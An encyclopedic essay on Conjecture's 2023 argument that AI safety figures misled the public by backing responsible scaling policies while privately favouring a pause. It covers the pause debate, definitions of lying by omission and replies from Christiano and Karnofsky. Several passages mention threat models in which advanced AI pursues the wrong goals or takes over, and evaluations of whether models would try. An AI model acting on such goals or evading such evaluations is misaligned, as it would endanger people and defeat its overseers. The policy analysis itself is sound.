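# "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy": Conjecture's case for speaking openly about AI extinction risk

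## The dispute over pausing AI in 2023

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* is a short essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the London AI company Conjecture. It appeared on 24 October 2023, about a week before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. Leahy and Alfour accused many people in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and policy staff who worry about advanced AI, of lying about their views. They wrote that these people privately wanted a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In public, they wrote, the same people backed something milder, usually a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which is a developer's published rule for which dangerous capabilities would make it stop until it had stronger protections in place.

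The dispute stems from the fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. This "extinction risk" is narrower than "catastrophic risk", which includes disasters that most people would survive. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) summarise the pessimists' reasoning in *The Problem*. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that systems well beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, and that current methods will very likely give them the wrong ones. A system that capable with the wrong goals would, they argue, be lethal, and they expect extinction if anyone builds one with today's understanding. Many people in the field give lower but still substantial odds. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25 per cent.

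### Conjecture and ControlAI

Leahy came to AI safety from building language models. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a grassroots online community that, according to ControlAI's profile page *Connor Leahy*, built the first open-source large language models. According to the notes to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), Alfour had designed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy before OpenAI's GPT-3 alarmed him. The two met through EleutherAI and started Conjecture with Sid Black in late 2021.

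When it introduced itself to the public in April, Conjecture (2022) described its purpose as scaling up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It was a for-profit company whose venture backers included the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders reasoned that a company with products could attract investment quickly and still leave its researchers free, and they kept complete control of it. They also kept research secret by default, in case some results helped others build dangerous systems. The founders plainly did not think that everyone should publish everything they know, though withholding a technical result is different from withholding an opinion about what governments should do.

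Conjecture's political work ran partly through ControlAI, a campaign group. ControlAI's *About Us* page now calls it a non-profit and lists Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive, but in October 2023 it was harder for outsiders to tell who was behind it. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), complained in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's essay that ControlAI was an anonymous group trying to turn people against responsible scaling policies (RSPs). It had rented a truck to circle Parliament Square in London, with a screen playing clips of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, talking about the odds of disaster. The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Another commenter, Peter Barnett, then noticed that the group's website now named Miotti as director, "also working at Conjecture", which it had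 not done on 18 October.

Anonymity looked awkward for a campaign so close to an essay about candour, although campaigners can hide their names and still be frank about their message. The tie is now public. Alfour advises ControlAI and wrote a plan for banning superintelligence, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, with Miotti and Amadori. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI to run its American work.

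### From the pause letter to the summit

The idea of stopping AI development became widely known in March 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Leahy signed it. In this debate, a pause or moratorium means halting the development of more capable AI, by law or by agreement. People could keep using existing systems.

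Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a six-month pause was far too short. He argued in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down AI development worldwide and indefinitely. Few others went as far in public. Leahy and Alfour later named Yudkowsky's article and a blunt post by his MIRI colleague Nate Soares as the clearest calls for a stop they had seen.

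In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that was much easier to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues call the three most cited living scientists in AI, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose companies kept building AI systems. The statement made extinction a respectable subject, but it committed its signers to no policy. Signing it showed that someone took the danger seriously, but not whether they wanted anyone to stop building AI.

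The British summit, due at the start of November, seemed like a chance to turn such worries into rules. Miotti and Wasil, writing for ControlAI, hoped that governments would agree to limit scaling, meaning the building of ever larger and more autonomous systems. They would have considered an endorsement of voluntary measures a failure. They had reason to expect such an endorsement, since "responsible capabilities scaling" was already among the summit's discussion topics. Leahy, who had been invited, warned in the *Guardian* four days before the essay came out that the summit risked achieving very little.

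### How a responsible scaling policy works

ARC Evals, the part of ARC that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. It is now an independent organisation called METR. The scheme is meant to keep protective measures ahead of a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer names in advance the capabilities it could not yet handle safely and the protections each would require. It tests its models often enough to catch early warning signs. If a model crosses a limit before the protections are ready, the developer stops making its systems more capable until the protections are in place. Outsiders must be able to check that the developer does all this.

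METR, then called ARC Evals, used biological weapons as one of its examples. If tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen, the developer must be able to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It must also be able to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improves. For capabilities that might lead to human extinction, or that would let AI automate AI research, ARC Evals thought the necessary protections might require major advances in basic science. In those cases, an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

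Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", and a model reached level 3 if, among other things, it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to test for this at least every time the effective computing power used to train its models grew fourfold, and to have much stronger security by the time a model reached level 3. It left level 4 mostly undefined, but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. It admitted that it did not yet know which safeguards level 4 systems would need.

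So an RSP, as written, does include a pause. The disagreement was over when the pause begins and who decides. ARC Evals also allowed that, in some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

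The current online text describes RSPs as a first step and says they could not replace regulation. ARC Evals reworded that paragraph on 26 October, two days after the essay was published, because readers had worried that it would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. People who argued about the proposal before then were reading a less guarded version.

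### The argument over conditional pauses

On 14 October, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wanted a pause should campaign for RSPs. He began by disclosing that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He had also spent three years at MIRI, so he already knew the case for stopping. He praised pause campaigners for building public support but objected that they had no definite policy for a government or company to adopt.

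Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and so should press for an RSP to include that condition. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but did not think was realistic yet. He thought even a full stop would most likely come about through RSPs whose thresholds nobody could meet.

Hubinger's plan distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought careful engineers could already do the first reliably, but nobody knew how to do the second. Early RSPs could therefore rely on showing that models were too weak to take over, and state explicitly that the safety tests were still to be added. Meanwhile, governments would turn the companies' promises into law. By the time models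 were strong enough to be dangerous, either researchers would understand their inner workings well enough to certify them, or the law would block further scaling until they did.

The reasoning was also political. Companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict rules now if the rules take effect later. Regulators also find it easy to act once most of an industry has made a promise and a reckless minority has not.

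A pause stops development immediately until someone shows that it is safe to resume, while an RSP lets development continue until a test detects danger. The two policies are equivalent, as Hubinger claims, only if the test detects the danger in time and the company then stops, voluntarily or because a government forces it to. These conditions were far from assured in 2023. When Hubinger wrote, one company had an RSP and no government required them. A reader who reviewed the post in early 2025 thought its title was roughly right for RSPs backed by international regulation but wrong for voluntary ones.

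Miotti and Wasil made this reversed burden of proof the first of their five objections. They pointed out that in other dangerous industries a company must show that its plans are safe before it proceeds, whereas an RSP lets it presume safety until an evaluator finds danger. They also objected that no one could enforce the promises, that the exit clause left each company to judge its rivals, and that nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Those points are hard to answer. Their claim that RSPs need not say whether a company will pause is weaker, because ARC Evals listed such a statement among the components of a good RSP, though nothing obliged companies to meet that standard. Instead of RSPs, they wanted a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system, set at 10^24 operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only a single international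 institution could exceed it.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader raised a different worry, that the way supporters talked about RSPs would mislead policymakers. The existing policies were vague about which tests a company would run and what it would do if a model failed them. The reader did not blame the drafters, since the science was young, and even thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might break its policy in an emergency. But the reader thought an official who read the public documents would conclude that RSPs could do far more than they could, and that people who wanted a moratorium were on the unrealistic fringe. The reader wanted supporters to say outright that voluntary promises were not enough and that government intervention would be better.

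The same reader added that the prospects of a moratorium depended partly on what respected groups said about it. This is an argument about the Overton window, the range of policies that people can publicly propose and still be taken seriously. On this view, each expert who calls a policy unrealistic makes it slightly less realistic. Another commenter disliked the name "responsible scaling policy", because a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue. Miotti and Wasil quote the physicist Max Tegmark comparing "responsible scaling" to "clean coal". The general charge is safety-washing, which means using the language of safety to make risky development look acceptable.

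Hubinger replied that he was glad to see people pushing for strong measures, and definitely agreed that a moratorium or a licensing regime would be great as well. He still thought good RSPs were the most effective way to a pause that he knew of. A policymaker who had read only his post would have seen its praise for campaigners and its judgement that a full stop was not yet realistic, but not his support for a moratorium or a licensing regime, which he stated only when directly challenged.

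### What outsiders could not see

By late October, safety advocates were split between those who wanted development to stop at once and those who wanted it to stop when certain conditions were met. Outsiders could not tell how large either camp was, because people who supported RSPs for different reasons would sign the same letters and give officials the same advice. Some might think a conditional stop was the best policy. Others might think an immediate stop was much better, but support RSPs because they saw no chance of getting one. For these people, the ideal policy (what they would choose if everyone agreed) differed from the recommended policy (what they advised under the circumstances).

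The community's members had historical reasons to keep the two apart. For about a decade, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and the people they supported found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the American government. Campaigners call this quiet work to influence companies and officials the inside game, as opposed to the outside game of pressuring them publicly. Someone playing the inside game could fear that if they called for a shutdown, they would lose the access that made them useful.

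A former Conjecture employee wrote soon afterwards, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, though the writer had grown more sympathetic to government insiders since moving to Washington. In a later post, *On lies and liars*, Alfour wrote that the danger was hard to admit mainly because people's true opinions "are not common knowledge". Officials preparing for the summit could not tell from the signatures on the extinction statement how many signers would have stopped AGI development that week if they could.

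## What the essay argues

Leahy and Alfour open with a line of reasoning they say they kept hearing when they discussed pauses with AI safety people, investors, business peers and politicians. People who reason this way think stopping AGI progress would be great but infeasible, so they plan to advocate something feasible instead. They think that if they also voiced a belief that sounded too extreme, others would take their feasible proposal less seriously, so they plan to be tactical in what they say while avoiding outright lies.

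Leahy and Alfour say that people who reason like this are lying, even if they never say anything false. Their definition of lying includes "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels.

Leahy and Alfour also call this kind of lying a "terrible strategy". This is separate from the charge of dishonesty, since someone could accept either claim and reject the other. They argue that each expert who privately wants a stop but does not say so makes those who do say it look more eccentric, which makes it harder for everyone else to speak openly. They say "YOU ARE the Overton window" to readers who feel stuck in it.

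Their newest example is the RSP. Leahy and Alfour write that because many of its supporters said so little about wanting a stop, the two repeatedly heard that theirs was a minority view and that most of the community thought there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They mostly used "the community" to mean the circle around Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field.

Leahy and Alfour cite two public statements. They say Dario Amodei used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. He did say something close to that on the Logan Bartlett Podcast on 6 October, though he expressed some sympathy for the worried end of the spectrum. He also said that pausing did not make much sense to him. If he meant that, he was openly stating a view that Leahy and Alfour dislike. Their second example, ARC's description of its proposal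 as a "pragmatic middle ground", is better. They also accuse Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of RSPs, of "the loudest silence".

The evidence about what people privately believed is weaker, because it comes from conversations that Leahy and Alfour do not date, count or attribute. They instead offer a test, which is that anyone who thinks a saner world would stop can write so in public. Doing so would show that a person is being candid, but staying silent would not show that they are hiding a belief, since they may disagree. When Leahy and Alfour posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, one reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed the statement. The reader feared that the new standard would "lead to accusations that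 genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty".

### Risk, ideal policy and advice

Leahy and Alfour want people to say, roughly, that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that if it does not, there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. This combines a belief about risk with an ideal policy. Their complaint about RSPs concerns a recommended policy, which need not match the ideal one. A belief about risk also does not settle what the ideal policy is, since an expert might put the risk at 20 per cent and still oppose a stop, perhaps because less careful developers would catch up.

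A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, gave rough odds of doom, warning that they were not well considered. The commenter put the overall chance at 35 per cent. It would fall to 25 per cent if an American executive order paused scaling in 2024, to 5 per cent if a good regulator began enforcing something like responsible scaling policies (RSPs) that year, and to 3 per cent if the whole world halted AI progress for a decade or more, starting with the hardware.

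The commenter shares Leahy and Alfour's alarm about risk and thinks a worldwide halt would be slightly safer than anything else on the list. But the commenter would prefer well-enforced RSPs to a pause in scaling alone, and does not think that every future without a stop carries a risk above 10 per cent. They suggested that this complexity was a major reason people did not say "obviously, a full pause would be better". For instance, if companies stopped training larger models while chip factories kept running, they could scale up very quickly once the pause ended.

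That is a good reason for not signing somebody else's slogan, but a poor one for saying nothing about the ideal policy, since the commenter had just described one in a few lines. Another reader suggested that in this case people and organisations should publish both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for, and the commenter agreed that clear statements of ideal policy seemed good.

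### "Lying for personal gain"

In the harsher middle part of the essay, Leahy and Alfour say that the people they confront always offer the same excuses: it doesn't feel like lying, they never state what they don't believe, and the inside game requires tact. They answer that if you speak mainly to mislead people about what you believe, and do so to gain influence, "you are lying for personal gain". They blame this habit for the safety-washing of the race to AGI, and say that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community. They think a community that rewards people for gaining influence this way will see more people do it. They want a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters, and say that anyone who breaks it needs a much better reason than a promise to use the influence well.

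Intentions did not matter under the opening definition, but this accusation requires that the speaker is trying to mislead people for gain, so it needs more evidence. Leahy and Alfour report excuses that fit the charge in some cases, but those cannot establish the motives of everyone who endorsed RSPs.

A LessWrong reader who agreed with most of the essay also objected to the phrase "personal gain". The reader argued that few people would use it for someone who seeks influence in order to bring about a wonderful future for everybody, and that if it did apply, any practical step towards an unselfish goal would also count as personal gain. Another reader defended the phrase, arguing that if Alice lies to gain influence that she hopes to use for good, she will promote her own idea of the good, so the influence is a gain for her. The critic then applied the essay's own standard, arguing that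 people who hear "lying for personal gain" will predictably picture someone selfish, and will believe something false if the person isn't. The critic seems right, and the essay would lose little without the phrase.

### When honesty looks dangerous

Leahy and Alfour then address the obvious worry that a candid expert may make enemies, lose influence and be able to help less. They say people should be honest even if, from their own point of view, honesty makes doom more likely.

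The essay frames the choice between candor and strategic lying as a conflict between deontology, which judges acts by rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by results, but nearly all its reasons are about results. It argues that politicking has more unintended effects than people expect, because it hurts potential allies at random and makes lying more acceptable. Junior people copy leaders, funders and early employees, so one senior person's evasions spread. The essay also argues that extinction risk had become a mainstream topic by late 2023, so a candid person could gain allies where they would once have looked weird. If these claims are true, an expert who expects honesty to raise the danger has probably miscalculated, but they don't settle what an expert should do if the calculation is correct.

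A forum commenter with a background in animal advocacy doubted that other social movements would have made progress without compromising and meeting people where they were. The commenter accepted that boldly stating the ideal could have a role, but wanted a much more detailed argument for doing only that. Another reader replied by citing the "radical flank effect", in which a group with strong demands makes moderate demands easier to accept. If that effect is real, a movement may need both kinds of advocate. This does not quite support Leahy and Alfour, because they want the moderates to change what they say.

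The essay ends with a hopeful scenario. In it, ARC and Open Philanthropy issue a press release saying that in a sane world all AGI progress should stop, and that if it doesn't, there is more than a 10 per cent chance that we all die. Safety staff at the AI companies, and company leaders who agree, repeat this publicly. They then coordinate openly against organisations, and groups within them, that keep racing to build AGI. They agree on a plan with the stated goal of a world where humanity's existence is not at risk, and pursue it without compromising their beliefs. Leahy and Alfour admit that each person would "suffer a personal hit in the short term", but think this would delay AGI far longer than any scaling policy.

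### Why nobody wants to go first

Leahy and Alfour do not formally work out why a press release from two organisations would set off everything else, but a toy model, which is not from the essay and uses invented numbers, shows how it could. Suppose that ten experts all privately want a stop, and that each values saying so at 4 points. Speaking carries a penalty of 10 points, minus one for each other expert who speaks, because a speaker looks less strange in company. Staying silent scores 0.

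| Others who speak | Cost of speaking | Net gain from speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 7 | −3 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

An expert who speaks while everyone else is silent loses 6, so silence is stable. Candour is stable too, because each expert gains 3 when all ten speak and would give that up by going quiet. All ten would be better off if everyone spoke, but no one can bring that about alone. An expert breaks even when six others speak. If we assume that experts speak when they would break even, six who commit to speaking regardless will bring in the remaining four. If only five commit, the other five will stay silent and each committed speaker will lose 2.

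So the experts in the model may be silent for reasons other than cowardice, and the solution is for enough of them to speak up together. This is the best argument for Leahy and Alfour's focus on large organisations, whose statements could add several speakers at once. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that a claim of extinction risk above 10 per cent sounds a lot less weird from 50 people at well-known institutions than from Eliezer Yudkowsky alone.

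The model assumes that all ten experts want a stop, and it fails if even a few do not. Suppose that four do not. Each of the other six can then have at most five fellow speakers, so anyone who speaks loses at least 5, and silence is the only stable outcome. An outsider could not tell this group from one in which everyone agrees but nobody dares to speak. The forum reader's question about what people actually believed therefore matters as much to the strategy as to the moral charge.

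It also assumes that speaking is risky because other experts stay silent, but officials' reactions may matter more. If officials kept the penalty at 5 or above however many experts spoke, nobody would gain by speaking. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the former Conjecture employee had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk. The other participant thought that the people who spoke out in 2023 were the ones who moved policy, and that they might have done so years earlier. But he allowed that they might have been ridiculed before ChatGPT and GPT-4, in which case the penalty fell because of the technology.

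Some speakers may even make things harder for others. Policy people call this "poisoning the well", and a LessWrong commenter who had interviewed several of them described how it works. Enthusiastic newcomers get meetings with congressional staff, show that they don't know how Congress works, and propose a licensing scheme. Six months later, an established group brings a very similar scheme to people who already associate it with fools. The commenter thought the effect was real, but also guessed that policy people were preventing the Overton window from moving by all trying to stay inside it.

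Finally, real experts differ in how much they value candour. If the ten experts have values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, one person speaking starts a chain that ends with everyone speaking. If the 8 is changed to a 7, the chain stops after two people. Nobody could have known in October 2023 which case the AI safety community resembled.

Even universal candour would not be enough to bring about a stop, because governments and companies would still have to act. Joe Collman makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept. In a comment in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, he wrote that a stop is much less likely if most influential people do not even realise that experts would ideally want one.

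### Three ways to support an RSP

The leading objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was to the word "lie". One commenter, whose reply another reader described as by far the most upvoted, argued that Leahy and Alfour had won their argument by how they defined the word. The commenter said that hiding a belief may be misleading or even dishonest, but people don't usually call it a lie, or they call it a "lie by omission". The commenter thought the essay would have been much better with a word like "mislead".

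The commenter also denied that promoting a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. Another reader called this pedantic, saying everyone could see what Leahy and Alfour meant. But an accusation of dishonesty depends on which conduct counts as dishonest, so the objection is substantive.

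The wage example shows that people don't have to campaign for their ideal, but it is a weaker defense of someone whose audience misunderstands them. Most people expect campaigners to ask for what they can win, and few would take support for a $15 wage as proof that the supporter thinks $20 is too high. In 2023, officials had much less basis for judging whether an AI expert who endorsed an RSP wanted something stricter. A LessWrong commenter compared supporting RSPs to supporting partial cuts in nuclear weapons, which people do without adding that they would prefer world peace, but conceded that there was probably less common knowledge in the AI case.

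An expert who would stop AGI development if that were possible might support RSPs because it is not, and say only that RSPs are good and that companies should adopt them. Under the essay's definition, this is a lie if listeners conclude that the expert sees no need to stop and the expert could have foreseen that, but not if they conclude only that the expert likes RSPs.

Read literally, though, the definition counts far too much as lying. One LessWrong reader gave the example that he takes iron supplements once a week, and anyone who talks to him briefly will assume he doesn't. He cited the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers normally offer as much information as the conversation needs, and wondered what would give him a duty to announce his views on AI, suggesting that perhaps being an influential voice on the subject would. That seems sensible, since an expert who advises a government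 on AI owes it more openness than they owe a stranger at a party.

Most philosophers and ordinary speakers would hesitate to call the bare endorsement a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a standard condition for lying is that the liar makes a statement, which rules out lies of omission. In the experiments in *Lying by Omission* (2021), almost no participants counted an omission as a lie when they had more flexible ways to express themselves. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, is closer to Leahy and Alfour's view. He thinks that silence can amount to lying where people can take it as a communication, and that half-truths can be just as misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

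Silence is much harder to defend when someone has asked a direct question. A forum commenter cited Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission, reasoning that Altman's worst fear was surely extinction or something worse.

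If an expert who would like a moratorium praises RSPs as the sensible middle ground between two extremes, a listener would place them in the centre, even though they have much in common with the people at one end. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, which preserves the original wording of the proposal, came close to this kind of praise. It offered RSPs as a potential middle ground between those who think AI could be extremely dangerous and "seek things like moratoriums", and those who think it is too early to worry.

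One LessWrong commenter objected that calling something a pragmatic middle ground does not imply that nothing better exists. Another replied that the phrase still loosely suggests that aiming for a pause is not sensible and needs no discussion. The first then said only that the phrase "doesn't strongly imply" this, and agreed that ARC Evals should have noted that its conclusion was not entirely obvious. METR revised the page, replacing "a pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal" and stating that RSPs were intended to appeal to both groups. The new wording describes the policy but not its supporters' position. Since views within ARC Evals varied, the old wording does not prove that anyone there hid a wish to stop. But the phrase would be misleading coming from someone who did want to stop, and in that case Leahy and Alfour's complaint is strong, whether or not "lie" is the right word.

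The expert could instead say, "I would stop if I could, and I support this because I cannot." That passes the essay's test because it reveals both the ideal policy and the reason for recommending another. The expert could still campaign for RSPs full time. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy publicly took roughly this position within days.

### Alfour's later answer

Soon after the essay came out, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Alfour agreed in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation* that its point could have been put better. Habryka had let the essay stand because he saw nobody else making these points. Alfour said he was bad at writing but had to start somewhere.

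Alfour returned to the definition of lying in *On lies and liars*. Some readers had insisted to him that lies of omission are not lies. One argued that because the courtroom oath requires witnesses to tell "the whole truth" as well as "nothing but the truth", leaving things out must be different from lying. Alfour noted that this person also planned to keep withholding their most relevant opinions from the public.

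Alfour now defined lying as communicating "anti-information", information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers omission, misdirection and ambiguity as well as plain falsehood. It also covers accidents, such as misjudging an audience or sincerely repeating the convenient arguments of one's group. He gave the example of a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and was certain about each new one. Alfour called this lying because the colleague could simply have stopped saying false things, though most people would call it self-deception or bluster.

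This definition is broad enough to need exceptions, which Alfour provided. It is right to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is. Bluffing in a game is harmless. People may also lie to protect their private lives. For example, the public has no right to know whether a famous person is gay.

He reserves the word "liar" for someone with a predictable pattern of lying, usually about a particular subject. He means the word to help listeners decide whom to rely on, and the same person may be trustworthy about everything else. He also wants people to punish these patterns. He argues that if lying has no consequences, liars gain an advantage over everyone around them and others learn to copy them. He wants liars to face some consequence, but he does not want anyone to expel or insult them. He thinks chasing every small lie among friends would waste time, but he wants extremely high standards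 on extinction risk.

This makes the view more humane, but it also undercuts the essay's title. If a person can lie by accident, or while being as honest as they know how, then showing that they lied does not show that they were afraid. A LessWrong commenter had already complained that Leahy and Alfour never argue that anyone is a coward. The former Conjecture employee in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* also felt that the "lying" and "cowardice" frames were off.

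*On lies and liars* gives a better answer than the essay to the expert who thinks that honesty would raise the danger. Alfour writes that rules such as "don't misrepresent your beliefs" are very hard to beat, and that it is much easier to feel you have beaten one than to do it. If you find a clever reason why your case is an exception, you are probably wrong. A consequentialist can accept this argument because it is about human error, but it still allows for rare cases in which the exception is real.

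Readers found other problems. One asked Alfour to name his five most controversial political opinions, arguing that keeping them to himself would be a lie of omission. His exception for private life partly answers this, as does the essay's limiting of its norm to "grave matters", but political opinions are often about grave matters. Another reader knew things from work that contracts forbade him to reveal. He asked whether, when the answer to a question depended on them, he should give his true belief and risk exposing the secret, or say what he would have believed without it. An expert can often avoid this choice by saying there is something they cannot discuss, but sometimes the refusal gives the secret away.

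The former Conjecture employee drew a more practical line, judging it bad to say "there's some chance of catastrophe" when you think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely, but probably fine to leave extinction out of a meeting where it would take too long to explain. People could keep their associations to themselves, but should answer honestly if asked and not ask others to play them down. Some governance people had asked the writer to downplay their friendship, so an honest answer would have looked like a betrayal.

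The hardest question for Alfour was who must be able to predict that a statement will mislead. The most workable test is probably whether a reasonably careful speaker would expect this audience to reach a false conclusion. A commenter pointed out that if the test depended on what the actual speaker could predict at the time, nobody could lie by accident. Listeners who could predict it would discount what they heard and not be misled, and nobody could apply a test that required knowing the whole truth about the world. The careful-speaker test excludes some of what Alfour counts as accidental lies, including many that come from sincerely repeating the views of one's group. But it still covers the cases that mattered most in October 2023, and it means that what counts as a lie can change as people learn how others hear them. Once Leahy and Alfour had reported that people were taking support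 for RSPs as a judgment against stopping, a supporter who privately wanted a stop had less excuse for being surprised.

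## How the people accused and others replied

Paul Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour had called the loudest, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) on the same day as their essay. In a comment under the essay, he explained that he had written his piece the week before because several people had asked him to write something, so it was not a reply. He did not think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of building it more slowly. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to slow down.

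### Christiano's ideal and his advice

Christiano thought that AI developers were unprepared for very powerful systems because they lacked the science to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security even to train it safely. He wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be "pausing immediately until we were better prepared". He meant a long, effectively enforced worldwide pause that included a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware. He thought such a pause would have serious downsides and was unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of danger.

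He was less sure about a pause that covered only large training runs in the West, because developers could quickly catch up afterwards using newly made chips, and some of the work might move to countries with laxer rules.

He recommended RSPs straight away, with regulation to follow as soon as possible. He wrote that voluntary action was not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. If he had thought RSPs would make regulation harder, he would have had significant reservations about them. But people who knew more about policy had generally told him they would help, and where he had promoted them, the most likely alternative seemed to be less action.

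Christiano thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. One commenter called this "wild" and expected RSPs to produce a pause of a few years at most. The commenter guessed that even a strong international treaty would only lower the risk of catastrophe from about 60 to 50 per cent (a forecast the commenter disowned in March 2026). Christiano replied that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, good RSPs would in effect require a much longer pause. He was also assuming international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to join. He still thought this would take significantly less political will than a global moratorium. But it is very different from a voluntary company policy, and officials who heard only the tenfold figure could easily have thought it applied to the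 kind of RSP that Anthropic had just published.

Christiano came close to what the essay asked for. He put his ideal policy in writing and explained why he recommended a different one. He gave no odds that everyone would die, but he said people could reasonably object to private companies causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction, even after a tenfold cut. That suggests a starting risk of about 10 per cent, though he did not present this as his own estimate. He also said openly that companies could defensibly continue for now if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to growing danger, a view Leahy and Alfour would reject.

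### Karnofsky and the partial pause

Three days after the essay, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy went further, writing for himself and not the foundation. He first disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had spent much of the previous few months promoting RSPs, and several people had told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause.

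Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at 10 to 90 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrived relatively soon on the current path. If it were all up to him, he wrote, the world would pause now. He would stop general improvements to AI capabilities, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic research that contributed significantly to those improvements. Work could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before that risk grew. He thought this cycle might last decades.

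He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger one would be catastrophically dangerous. Security was also poor, and if thieves stole and spread a model's weights, other people might later find ways to make that model more capable.

He hesitated to campaign for a pause because he might get a partial one. If only some countries stopped, many researchers might move to others. Like Christiano, he feared a burst of progress after a ban that covered training runs but not chips. He also thought developers might find a way around such a ban. Loosely written rules might restrain only the people who took the danger seriously.

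Karnofsky gave two examples, with little confidence in his verdict on either. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs beyond the current state of the art until someone found a convincing way to limit the risks. Even if enforcement was weak at first and the law did nothing about hardware, it would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and there was a good chance that the next administration would overturn it. People could describe either policy as "pausing AI", so an expert who endorsed a pause without saying which kind would leave officials with little to act on.

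Karnofsky saw responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a compromise with people who thought the risks were far-fetched, expected safety research to keep up, or cared most about America staying ahead. He thought they might all agree that some conditions would justify stopping, even if they disagreed about which. He admitted that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient. He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules, and that supporters of RSPs should be open about such views.

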